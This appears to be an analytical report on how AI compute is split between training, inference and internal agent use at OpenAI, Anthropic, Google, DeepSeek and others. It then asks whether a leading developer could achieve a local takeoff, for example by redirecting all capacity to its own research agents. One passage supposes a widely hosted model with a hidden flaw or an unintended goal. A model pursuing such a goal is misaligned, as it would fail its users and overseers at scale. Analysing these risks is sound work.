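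Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 is about 870,000 H100-equivalents. That probably excludes the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks these could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total. Because they would all be used for inference, they would raise the inference figure by up to 50%, to about 1.3 million. Microsoft has paid OpenAI no share of the revenue from this service since they renegotiated their contract in April 2026, so the work is now counted in neither OpenAI's computing nor its revenue.

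These figures also put rough limits on OpenAI's share of the world's inference arithmetic. If there were 16 million working chips and all those outside OpenAI were running models for users, OpenAI's 870,000 would have been about 6% of the inference total. If only a third of the others were, its share would have been about 15%. Its share of developers' revenue in late 2026 was much larger, at 25% to 47%. Much of the world's AI hardware recommends videos or chooses advertisements, which few people would count as equivalent to writing software or answering questions. Excluding that work would raise OpenAI's share of inference.

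### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning makes it hard to tell training from inference by looking at the hardware, because the model writes out its attempts at problems just as it would write answers for a customer. Training on those attempts takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as writing them. But writing is so inefficient that it can still take up most of the time. At the 2% and 40% utilisation used earlier, the chip time per token is proportional to

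$$\frac{2}{0.02} = 100 \;\text{ for writing} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{6}{0.40} = 15 \;\text{ for training on it}$$

The chips would then spend 87% of their time writing, or more if the developer threw away some attempts. An observer who saw only what each chip was doing might conclude that the developer was mostly running models, even though almost all of that activity was training.

How tokens are classified still depends on their purpose. If an agent fixes a real fault in the company's code, for example, the tokens it uses count as internal use because someone needed the repair. If the developer later trains a model on a record of that session, the new computation counts as training, but the original tokens remain internal use.

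An AI agent that does research creates a different problem, because a little inference can direct a lot of training. Suppose an agent writes a short program that starts an experiment on a thousand chips. The agent's tokens count as internal use and the experiment as training. Measuring the agent's work in tokens makes it look negligible, even though the agent directed all the computation in the experiment.

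### How much computing internal agents need

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had about 30,000 agents running at once. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of that month, so it had nearly six agents per employee. Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express.

Running 30,000 agents may take only a small part of Anthropic's total computing capacity. If each agent generates 50 tokens a second without pausing, together they generate 1.5 million tokens a second, or 0.13 trillion a day. At 2% utilisation, one H100-equivalent generates about 200 tokens a second with the 50-billion-parameter model in the example. The agents would therefore need about 7,500 H100-equivalents to generate output and a few hundred more to process new input. This is less than 1% of the 1.19 million that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. With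 a model that has 300 billion active parameters, they would need about 48,000, or 4%.

Training and experiments therefore probably made up most of the 66% or more that went to training, research and internal use. This could be wrong if each agent starts many others that the count leaves out, or if Anthropic uses Claude heavily for work it does not describe as agents, such as checking the output of other models.

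Internal use is also growing fast enough to make any such estimate obsolete within months. An October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. The earlier figure for a thousand average researchers was 0.6 trillion tokens a day. Six more doublings would bring that to 38 trillion, well above the 22 trillion that OpenAI's API was handling in March. Growth would have to slow as the researchers ran short of chips, unless OpenAI diverted chips from customers or training.

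### Adding internal use to a provider's share

Counting internal use raises a provider's share only if that provider's ratio of internal to served work is higher than the other providers' average. If every provider ran one internal token for every ten it served, the totals would grow by 10% and the shares would stay the same.

The effect can be large when providers differ. The table below compares only Anthropic and OpenAI, using their chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI has 870,000 H100-equivalents serving users and 870,000 for research and development. On the highest estimates for paying customers and free access in the first half of 2026, Anthropic has 400,000 serving users and 790,000 for everything else. The rows differ in how much of the computing outside serving is assumed to run models for the developer's own use.

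| Portion that is internal use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| None at either company | 31% | 69% |
| 10% at both | 33% | 67% |
| Half at both | 38% | 62% |
| Half at Anthropic, none at OpenAI | 48% | 52% |
| None at Anthropic, half at OpenAI | 23% | 77% |

The estimate for Anthropic's 30,000 agents suggests that the first two rows are closest to the truth for September 2026, if OpenAI's internal use was similarly small. The last two rows would require one company to switch half of its research computing to running its own agents while the other made no such change. In either case, customers could be buying as many tokens as before, so an analyst with perfect sales data would still put Anthropic's share of the two companies' work at 31%.

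## Testing whether inference concentration follows training concentration

If the developers that do most of the training also did most of the inference, an analyst could use training figures to estimate shares of running AI work. The example of the invented firms Alder, Birch and Cedar showed that developers can rank differently on training and inference. How much the two rankings differ among real developers depends partly on how one measures training, and developers publish little about their training.

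### Measures of training concentration

The most direct measure of training concentration is each developer's share of the computing used for research and training, which includes experiments as well as finished models. Usable figures exist for only two large developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s for research and training. Anthropic was using at least 610,000, if it still divided its spending as it had in the first half of the year. Epoch AI estimates total computing for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, but not how they divide it, and does not yet cover Chinese developers. If all five American developers devoted the same fraction of their computing to research and training, the HHI for that computing among them would be about 2,200, equivalent to four and a half equal firms. Adding the Chinese developers would probably lower it.

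Smaller developers are far behind these five. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses documents that two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, published before listing in Hong Kong. Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for research and development in the year to June 2025, and MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax.

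The largest training runs differ even more. Du lists about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, a 115-fold difference. Across the 18 models for which Du had both a price and training compute, the largest run was about 130 times the median. These figures are old, and Epoch AI has had little data on the training of closed models since early 2025. With its second-quarter 2026 results, Google announced that it had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger*. The ranking by largest run may therefore have changed.

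Denain and Wu also measured how much of each company's research spending went to finished models. They estimated the arithmetic that went into the released models and converted it to dollars, using a range of values for utilisation and rental prices. Finished models took 9.6% of research spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If two developers had equal research budgets and divided them as OpenAI and MiniMax did, one would spend 2.4 times as much as the other on finished models. (MiniMax's percentage depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train.)

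Another measure of concentration is the number of developers near the frontier, meaning the level of the best current models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Pichai had acknowledged that Google needed a larger base model to catch up with the leaders. A strict cut-off might therefore leave only two developers at the frontier. But on cybersecurity tests, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A cut-off loose enough to allow for that lag would include Z.ai, which had recently spent a twenty-third as much as OpenAI on research computing.

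### Why inference might follow training

Training and inference can use the same chips. A developer that has hardware for its experiments can switch some of it to serving customers when demand rises, while a developer without hardware has to find some first. This advantage grows when chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

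Revenue from inference can also pay for training. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which buys computing power, which produces better AI. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026. The paper puts every other company that mainly develops models below $1 billion.

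Investors supply much of the money, which weakens the loop. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes leaked accounts in which OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors presumably pay for research because they expect revenue later, so expected sales may matter more than current ones. There is also a delay, since Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. The chips it trains on today therefore reflect what it expected to need last year.

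The best model tends to attract customers, and the developer with the most training compute has the best chance of producing it. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi attributes partly to customers disliking several Claude Opus models while Astra was impressive. The effect was modest, since Anthropic's revenue still rose by nearly half in three months. Which model is best also depends on the customer. Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 points to 164, and much of Anthropic's revenue comes from programming.

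### Why they can come apart

A developer that publishes its weights can account for a large share of the world's tokens without owning the chips that generate them, because independent hosts can run its models. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a rapid rise in the computing used per answer would make open weights somewhat less important, because fewer people could afford to run the models at their best, even though anyone could still download them.

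Developers with little research computing can also learn from those with more by reading published papers, hiring researchers or training on a rival's output. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training, according to Denain and Wu. If copying reduces the need for experiments, developers behind the frontier should put more of their research budget into finished models. MiniMax did but Z.ai didn't, so the evidence from three companies is inconclusive. Epoch AI doubts that copying favours small developers much, because large developers can copy them too, especially when the small developers' models are open.

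Inference can run on hardware that is unsuitable for a large training run. Training a big model usually takes thousands of fast chips that constantly exchange results, whereas a copy of the finished model needs only a few chips and no connection to other copies. An older chip remains useful if it has enough memory, so a host can serve customers with hardware that no developer would choose to train its next model. It is unknown how much inference runs on such hardware, because developers don't disclose which chips they use for it.

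Google's cheap small models and existing audience are two other reasons for a gap. People who search on Google receive answers from its models without choosing Gemini over Claude. The Decoder reports that AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Search, had passed one billion monthly users and that its cost per answer had fallen to its lowest since launch. Pichai said that Google was seeing "tons of demand" for its small Flash models, and in the same call he named coding as an area needing improvement. Google could therefore process a very large number of tokens while its best model trailed its competitors' models.

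Google, Meta and SpaceX can also pay for training with revenue from their other businesses. Google's parent company earned $119.8 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from advertising and other services. Meta's AI lab had the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025 even though it sold little AI work, so companies can pay for research without the loop that You and Bye describe.

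### How a developer would divide its computing

A theory of how developers divide compute between training and inference gives a more precise reason to expect training and inference concentration to go together. It starts from the fact that a developer can often get the same performance either by training a model more or by letting it compute more for each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) measured this tradeoff for several techniques in *Trading off compute in training and inference*.

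For example, a developer can train a smaller model on more data. Each answer then takes less compute, but matching the larger model's quality requires so much more data that training takes more compute. Pruning, which removes the least important parameters and retrains the model, also increases training compute and reduces inference compute. A developer can instead use less compute for training and more for inference by having a weaker model make many attempts at a problem and keeping the best one.

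As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that each technique can cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten, in exchange for increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Repeated attempts allow much larger exchanges when checking an answer takes little compute, as it does for a computer program with automatic tests. They expect combining techniques to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, because similar techniques interfere with each other.

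Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by Ege Erdil, works out what this implies for a developer's budget. Erdil began by observing that a year of serving OpenAI's customers happened to take about as much computing as one training run. OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Large models at the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and each training token took three times as much arithmetic as an inference token, so a training run was equivalent to generating about 30 trillion tokens.

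Suppose a developer spends 1 unit of computing on training and 100 on inference. If ten times as much training allows ten times less inference at the same quality, it can switch to 10 units of each and cut the total from 101 to 20. More generally, suppose that *β* factors of ten in extra training save *α* factors of ten in inference. Performance then stays constant as long as $T^{\alpha} I^{\beta}$ does, where *T* is training computing and *I* is inference computing. Minimising the total, *T* + *I*, under that condition gives

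$$\alpha I = \beta T, \qquad \frac{T}{T+I} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

An even exchange (*α* = *β*) gives an even division. The table applies the formula to the largest exchange that Villalobos and Atkinson found for each technique. The formula assumes a constant rate of exchange, but the actual rates change over the course of each exchange.

| Technique | Change in training | Change in inference | Cheapest share for training |
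|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more data | 16-fold | 5-fold | 37% |
| Pruning | About 10-fold | About 10-fold | 50% |
| Search through possible moves in games | 40-fold | 40-fold | 50% |
| Repeated attempts, expensive checking | 10-fold | 28-fold | 59% |
| Repeated attempts, cheap checking | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 67% |

Training would take less than a tenth of the total only if the rate of exchange were far more lopsided than any of these. Erdil's main reservation is that the techniques may run out. A developer that has already made its model as efficient to run as it can might still use most of its computing for inference if enough people want to use the model. The theory also assumes developers know in advance how much demand there will be for a model.

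### Comparing the theory with company spending

The reported splits between serving models and other work are close to what the theory predicts. Research and training took about 74% of OpenAI's spending on cloud computing in 2024 and about half of its computing in 2025. At Anthropic, everything other than serving took at least 51% in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later. None of these splits is close to ten to one in either direction.

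The test is loose because it is unclear which spending belongs in *T*. If only finished models count, OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so training made up 22% of the combined spending instead of 74%. Experiments improve a developer's next model, but they also help with models several years away.

Timing matters just as much for a company that is growing quickly, because it does this year's research to serve next year's customers. Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at most $3.02 billion on serving customers and free users a year later. Training's share of the combined spending is at least 28% using these figures, compared with at least 66% when both figures come from the first half of 2026. The theory is compatible with both results, so it rules out little.

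Even divisions that satisfy the theory can rearrange a ranking. Suppose that every developer devotes between 50% and 74% of its computing to research, as OpenAI did in the two years with figures, and the rest to inference. A developer could then be sure of leading a rival in both only if it had more than 1.9 times as many chips:

$$\frac{0.50}{0.26} \approx 1.9$$

OpenAI had nearly three times as many H100-equivalents as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, but only 1.5 times as many as Anthropic and 1.1 times as many as Google DeepMind. The theory therefore explains why a developer with very few chips is unlikely to lead in training or inference, but it cannot rank the largest developers.

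### Ranking the main developers

The nearest date with figures for several measures is the end of 2025. Some of the token figures in the table below are estimates. Google's figure assumes steady growth between its published totals for 2025 and May 2026. ByteDance's figure is based on CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026), which reported in late March that daily use had passed 100 trillion tokens after growing by over 60% in less than two months. OpenAI's figure allows for growth in its API since October. Anthropic's figure is its revenue for the last quarter of 2025 divided by a price of $2 to $7 per million tokens.

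The computing figures are in H100-equivalents, and their ranks cover only the five American developers.

| Developer | Tokens per day, around January 2026 | Revenue, 2025 | All computing, end of 2025 | Research and training, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1st or 2nd (68 trillion) | Probably 2nd or 3rd | 2nd (1.58 million) | Unknown |
| ByteDance | 1st or 2nd (63 trillion) | Probably 4th or lower | Unknown | Unknown |
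| OpenAI | Probably 3rd (30 trillion) | 1st ($13.07 billion) | 1st (1.74 million) | Probably ahead of Anthropic (0.87 million) |
| Anthropic | 4th or lower (3–11 trillion) | Probably 2nd or 3rd ($4.59 billion) | 3rd (1.19 million) | Probably behind OpenAI (at least 0.61 million) |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | 4th (1.00 million) | Unknown |
| SpaceXAI | Unknown | Probably 4th or lower | 5th (about 0.6 million) | Unknown |
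| DeepSeek | Unknown | Probably 4th or lower | Unknown | Unknown |

Google's rank by revenue is a guess. At $2 per million tokens, its API traffic in October 2025 would have brought in about $7 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue and less than OpenAI's. ByteDance's rank follows from a report, summarised by Epoch AI, that found China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If that was also true in 2025, the six firms earned less than $2 billion in total.

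OpenAI's third place by tokens is also doubtful. LatePost, a Chinese outlet cited by CnTechPost, reported that only OpenAI, Google and ByteDance processed more than 100 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. OpenAI's API was handling 22 trillion a day that month, so ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products would have had to process at least 78 trillion, nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate for ChatGPT in October 2025. If LatePost is right, the three companies may have processed similar numbers of tokens.

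OpenAI and Google rank near the top on every measure that has figures for them. OpenAI leads Anthropic in all four columns. The rankings differ more for ByteDance, which handles a great many tokens but has little revenue, and for Anthropic, which earned far more than ByteDance from far fewer tokens. Meta had nearly as much computing as Anthropic but no comparable sales.

Only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have figures for both tokens and total computing, which is too few firms to establish a correlation. The order by tokens is Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, and the order by computing is OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. A correlation at least that high would arise by chance half the time, because three of the six possible orders give one. Even with four firms, only perfect agreement would be unlikely to arise by chance, with a probability of 1 in 24.

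Errors in the data also make the ranks less certain. Epoch AI's intervals for OpenAI's and Google's computing overlap, so their order could be reversed. Anthropic's token figure comes from its revenue, so its ranks for tokens and revenue are not independent evidence.

A correlation between training and inference is easier to find when the developers compared differ more in size. Yicai Global's *Tokens Are Becoming New Standard to Measure Tech Firm's Competitiveness* puts Z.ai's annual recurring revenue from its API at $249 million in 2025, about a fiftieth of OpenAI's total revenue. Z.ai's research computing was also a small fraction of OpenAI's. Small developers usually have little revenue and little research computing, so a sample with dozens of them would probably show a strong correlation, but it would not show whether the largest developers rank in the same order on both measures.

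### DeepSeek and ByteDance

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a large token share without a matching share of training. Its two listed models processed about 16 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter in the last week of November 2026, nearly three quarters of what OpenAI's entire API had handled daily in March. GPT-4.5's training run used about 115 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's, the latest DeepSeek run with a public estimate here. DeepSeek's newer models may have taken much more, and the comparison excludes experiments at both companies, so the difference in research computing could be much smaller.

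Most of those tokens probably ran on other companies' chips. When DeepSeek had to supply the hardware itself, it ran short and limited free users of its chatbot. With open weights, the share of tokens a developer's models generate is therefore not tied to its share of training. A host still needs chips, though, and DeepSeek's small supply limits its share as a host.

ByteDance processed far more tokens than DeepSeek is known to have processed, but it is a weaker test because its computing power is unknown. At the 10% utilisation used earlier, processing its 63 trillion tokens a day would take about 730,000 H100-equivalents running full time if the model had 50 billion active parameters, or about 150,000 if it had 10 billion. Anthropic used roughly 400,000 for customers and free users, well below the first estimate and well above the second.

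Video adds to the uncertainty. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* names AI-generated video as the main driver of ByteDance's token total. This fits ByteDance's 10% figure for video computing only if a video token takes much less computing than the average token. ByteDance's case is therefore evidence that a company can process more tokens than OpenAI while earning much less, but not that ByteDance has less computing.

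### Anthropic as the opposite case

Anthropic had about three quarters as much computing power as Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 but processed between 5% and 16% as many tokens as Google. It used at least half of its computing power for purposes other than serving models, and it sold mainly to businesses that pay high prices. It also had no search engine or phone operating system to help it reach a billion people.

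Anthropic's revenue provides a better test than its tokens because revenue can be tracked over time. The table gives Anthropic's share of the combined total for Anthropic and OpenAI. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $7.33 billion in 2025, compared with the $16.3 billion OpenAI spent on cloud computing. The 2026 row for computing compares Anthropic's annualized third-quarter figure with the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend for the year.

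| Anthropic's share of the two companies' total | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded revenue | 26% | 63% |
| Spending on computing | 31% | 44% |

Anthropic went from well behind OpenAI in revenue to well ahead, while its share of computing rose by a third as much. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Sales therefore did not grow in proportion to computing in this period. The 44% is also too high as a share of chips, because Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter computing on expensive short-term contracts.

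Computing may now be following revenue. Tom's Hardware puts the total of Anthropic's announced deals for future capacity at about $800 billion, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI during 2027. Training and revenue therefore look less connected in a snapshot from late 2026 than they might over several years.

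### Training costs and token prices

Du offers a more general estimate of the connection, based on models instead of companies. The regression relates the price *P* of a model's tokens to its training cost *C*:

$$\ln P = \text{constant} + \beta \ln C$$

Du found *β* = 0.432 for 18 models, so a model that cost twice as much to train had a price about 35% higher. GPT-4.5 cost about $340 million to train and DeepSeek-V3 about $5.4 million. This 63-fold difference corresponds to a price about six times as high (63 to the power 0.432).

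This would make revenue follow training spending more closely than token counts do. Suppose two developers each process half of all tokens, but one has spent 63 times as much on training its model. That developer would earn about six times as much per token and receive 86% of the revenue. Anthropic's high revenue from few tokens and DeepSeek's low revenue from many are both consistent with this pattern.

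The estimate is weak. The 95% interval implied by Du's standard error runs from about 0 to 0.86, which puts the expensive developer's revenue share in the example anywhere from 50% to 97%. Allowing for uneven scatter in the standard errors raises the p-value from 0.050 to 0.071. When Du compared models from the same vendor and adjusted for size, the coefficient fell to 0.129, which would make that revenue share 63%. That version estimates a separate price level for each of nine vendors from only 12 models, so it has almost no data left to estimate the effect of training cost.

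The regression also predicts individual prices badly, since training cost explains only 22% of the variation. GPT-4.5 launched at $75 per million input tokens, and Du classes DeepSeek-V3 among models that cost less than 50 cents. The actual gap was therefore at least 150-fold, rather than the predicted sixfold. Du interprets the coefficient as developers passing on part of their training costs. It is equally plausible that expensive training tends to produce better models, for which customers will pay more. Either way, the result concerns prices and does not show how many tokens each model processes.

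### How closely each measure follows training

Inference computation probably follows training computation fairly well across the whole field, because both need large numbers of chips and the known splits between them are not extreme. The evidence comes almost entirely from two American companies and is too thin to rank developers whose chip fleets differ by less than a factor of two.

Internal use should follow research computing even more closely, since a developer's own agents run on its own chips and much of their work is research. Little data supports this expectation beyond Anthropic's figure for its agents.

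Developers' revenue follows the scale of their training only roughly. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders in both, and developers with small research budgets have small revenues. But the leaders' ranking by revenue can change within a year, before their ranking by computing does, and Meta can train on a very large scale without selling much.

Token shares follow training poorly when each token counts equally, because companies behind the frontier can still process enormous numbers of tokens if their models are cheap or they already have an audience. The connection is weakest when the tokens of open-weight models are credited to their developers, as DeepSeek's position on OpenRouter shows. Crediting the hosts instead restores only the part of the connection that depends on having chips, and a host need not train any models.

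## Judging what a provider's share says about a local takeoff

How much a developer's share of running AI work matters depends on what the developer could do with a large one.

The argument that a provider's share matters depends on thinking of AI models as workers. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a future model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He used the same definition in January 2026, comparing such an AI to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel laureates (Fortune, 2026).

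If several developers had equally good models, each could run copies of its model to do research. The developer with the most inference capacity could run the most copies and would get the most research done.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a reason why holding a majority might matter more than merely being in front. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with 60% of world output keeps 60%. But if AI makes it possible to turn output directly into more labour, growth may speed up as output rises. Forethought models this with

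$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is starting output and *k* is a constant. Take two blocs that don't trade with each other and start with 60 and 40 units of output. By the time the first has doubled to 120, the second has reached only 60, so the first bloc's share has risen to 67%. When the first reaches 600, the second is at 100, and the share is 86%. A country that starts with 40% can't do this, because the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Half is also the threshold in Hanson's idea of a local explosion.

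But a developer could dominate AI research without reaching Forethought's threshold of half of all output, because output also takes factories, materials and human labour. A company with a monopoly on the best AI would control nearly all of the world's quality-adjusted cognitive labour but own very little of the world's $400 trillion of physical capital. Forethought imagines the company acquiring $1 trillion of capital and then having nine months before a rival catches up. The company's capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's in that time, which Forethought considers plausible but unlikely.

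### When fewer copies do more

A developer can also pull ahead by having a better model rather than more copies. The AI 2027 compute forecast shows this clearly in its figures for the agents a leading company would use for its own AI research, although those figures depend heavily on the rapid progress the scenario assumes. The daily totals below multiply the forecast's number of copies by their speed.

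| | First quarter of 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second, each | 230 | 430 |
| Tokens per day, all copies | 6 trillion | 22 trillion |
| Speed-up of AI progress | 4-fold | 2,000-fold |

The token count rises less than fourfold while the speed-up grows 500-fold, because the agents improve from superhuman programmers to superintelligence. The later total is still no more than OpenAI's API was handling in March 2026. Someone ranking companies by raw tokens would hardly notice the most powerful research workforce in the scenario.

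Weighting tokens by quality would solve this if anyone knew the weights. Even without them, a share shows how much better a developer's model would have to be. If a developer runs a fraction *x* of all AI work, and each unit of its work is worth *q* units of anyone else's, it does more than everyone else combined when

$$q > \frac{1-x}{x}$$

To match all other developers combined, a developer with 40% of the total needs a model whose work is worth 1.5 times as much as other models' work. With 20%, the work must be worth 4 times as much, and with 5%, 19 times as much.

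People disagree about whether a quality lead that large could last. Forethought expects rivals to copy quickly by default. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, one graph of performance against inference compute made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train on a model's answers. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues instead that once AIs have replaced human researchers, no human employee will know the important secrets, so leaks and spying should become much rarer. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

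Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks that AI has strong returns to scale and that small outfits will struggle to compete with giant data centres, so his group's war games usually have one leader and a few close followers. One of his readers expected more diversity because models already overtake one another regularly.

A lead in quality can also produce a larger share later. Forethought suggests that a company with far better demonstrations would attract more investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. An analyst who watched only the share would notice the lead late.

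### Who gets the results

Customers choose what a served model works on, and they seem to keep most of the benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was giving American consumers a surplus (what it is worth to them minus what they pay for it) of $172 billion a year, 54% more than a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic together had less than $18 billion in worldwide revenue in 2025. The two figures don't cover the same products, but the gap is wide enough to show that a provider can serve a lot of AI work without keeping most of its value.

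Customers get good terms because they can go elsewhere. An OECD report counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It calls the market highly oligopolistic but finds that the leading firms still face a lot of pressure. In an example from Forethought of how this could change, an American AI tells German workers how to build robots in an existing German factory. If several AI companies compete for the job, the German firm might keep most of the gain. If only one can do it, that company can charge monopoly prices. A 50% share could therefore bring a provider modest profits or most of the gains from trade, depending on how good the next-best model is.

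When a developer uses its AI internally, no customer shares in the results. According to thezvi, the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. For a local takeoff, a developer's share of the world's internal research therefore matters more than its share of sales.

### Many hosts running one model

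Low concentration among hosts can hide dependence on a single model. Suppose ten hosts each run 10% of the world's AI work. Seven use the same open-weight model, and the other three each use a different one. The HHI is 1,000 by host but 5,200 by model (70² + 3 × 10²). If the shared model has a hidden flaw, or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, 70% of the work could go wrong in the same way at the same time. More than 40 hosts offered DeepSeek's most popular model in November 2026, so this scenario is plausible.

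But running the same model doesn't make seven hosts one actor. Each can retrain its copy, add filters or switch it off. Copies also have different instructions and see different data. Amodei expects that copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained for particular jobs. Treating all the copies as one actor would require evidence that they coordinate across hosts, or that they share a tendency strong enough to override their users' instructions. It seems best to calculate the HHI both ways and treat a large difference as a reason to examine the model.

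### If a developer stopped serving customers

Sales figures reflect normal trade, which a developer could abandon. The following example shows how much a share might change if it did.

Suppose the world has 100 units of inference capacity and one developer controls 20, a larger share than OpenAI's estimated 6% to 15% at the end of 2025. The developer uses 18 units to serve customers and 2 to run agents for its own AI research. Some of its customers are AI researchers, and they use 0.9 of the 18 units for AI research. Of the 80 units elsewhere, 4 are used for AI research. The developer then cuts off every customer and gives all 20 units to its own research agents.

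| Units of inference capacity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own AI research | 2 | 20 |
| AI research by its customers | 0.9 | 0 |
| Its customers' other work | 17.1 | 0 |
| AI research on other providers' capacity | 4 | 4 |
| Developer's share of AI research | 29% | 83% |

The developer's internal workforce would grow tenfold. If its 2 units had been running 30,000 agents, the number Anthropic reported in September 2026, the 20 units could run 300,000. Rivals would also lose access to the answers its models give, so they could no longer train models on them.

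The developer's share would be 83% only if the other providers didn't react. If they doubled their research to 8 units, it would be 71%. If they moved a quarter of their 80 units to research, it would be 50%, and if they moved everything, it would return to 20%. To hold the developer below half, they would have to turn away many of their customers just as the developer's former customers were looking for a new supplier.

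These are shares of research labour, and AI research also needs chips for experiments. Amodei compares this to an air force, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much if you've run out of planes. Experiments also take time, and many have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In the AI 2027 forecast, the leading company never uses more than 6% of its computing to run AI researchers, because additional researchers wouldn't have enough chips for their experiments.

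A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let research output be proportional to

$$L^{a}E^{1-a}$$

where *L* is the capacity that runs agents, *E* is the capacity that runs experiments, and *a* is the weight of agents. Suppose the developer also has 20 units of chips for experiments, its share of research output starts at 29%, and other researchers keep all their experiment chips. At the end of 2027, AI 2027's leading company uses 6% of its computing to run researchers and 35% for experiments. If that were the most productive split, *a* would be about 0.15.

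| Weight of agents (*a*) | Use of the 18 freed units | Growth in research output | Share of research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All for agents | 10-fold | 83% |
| 0.5 | All for agents | 3.2-fold | 59% |
| 0.15 | All for agents | 1.4-fold | 37% |
| 0.15 | 4 for agents, 14 for experiments | 1.9-fold | 44% |

With the weight AI 2027's figures imply, the developer gets less than half of the world's research output even if nobody reacts. Nobody has measured *a* well, and it could change as agents get better at choosing experiments. The effect of a sudden reallocation is therefore much less certain than the tenfold growth in agents suggests.

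### What would slow the move

Contracts would probably be the first obstacle for a developer that wanted to drop all its customers. OpenAI's planned withdrawal from Cursor relied on a clause about changes of ownership. Most customers have not recently changed owners, so the developer might have to break its agreements and pay damages. However, the takeoff might be over before a court ruled.

Lost revenue would stop a rich company only slowly. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at the end of June would pay for 13 quarters of computing at its third-quarter rate. If its spending on computing kept growing fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds, the money would last a little over a year, even if none of it went to staff. Lenders and chip suppliers would probably lose confidence earlier.

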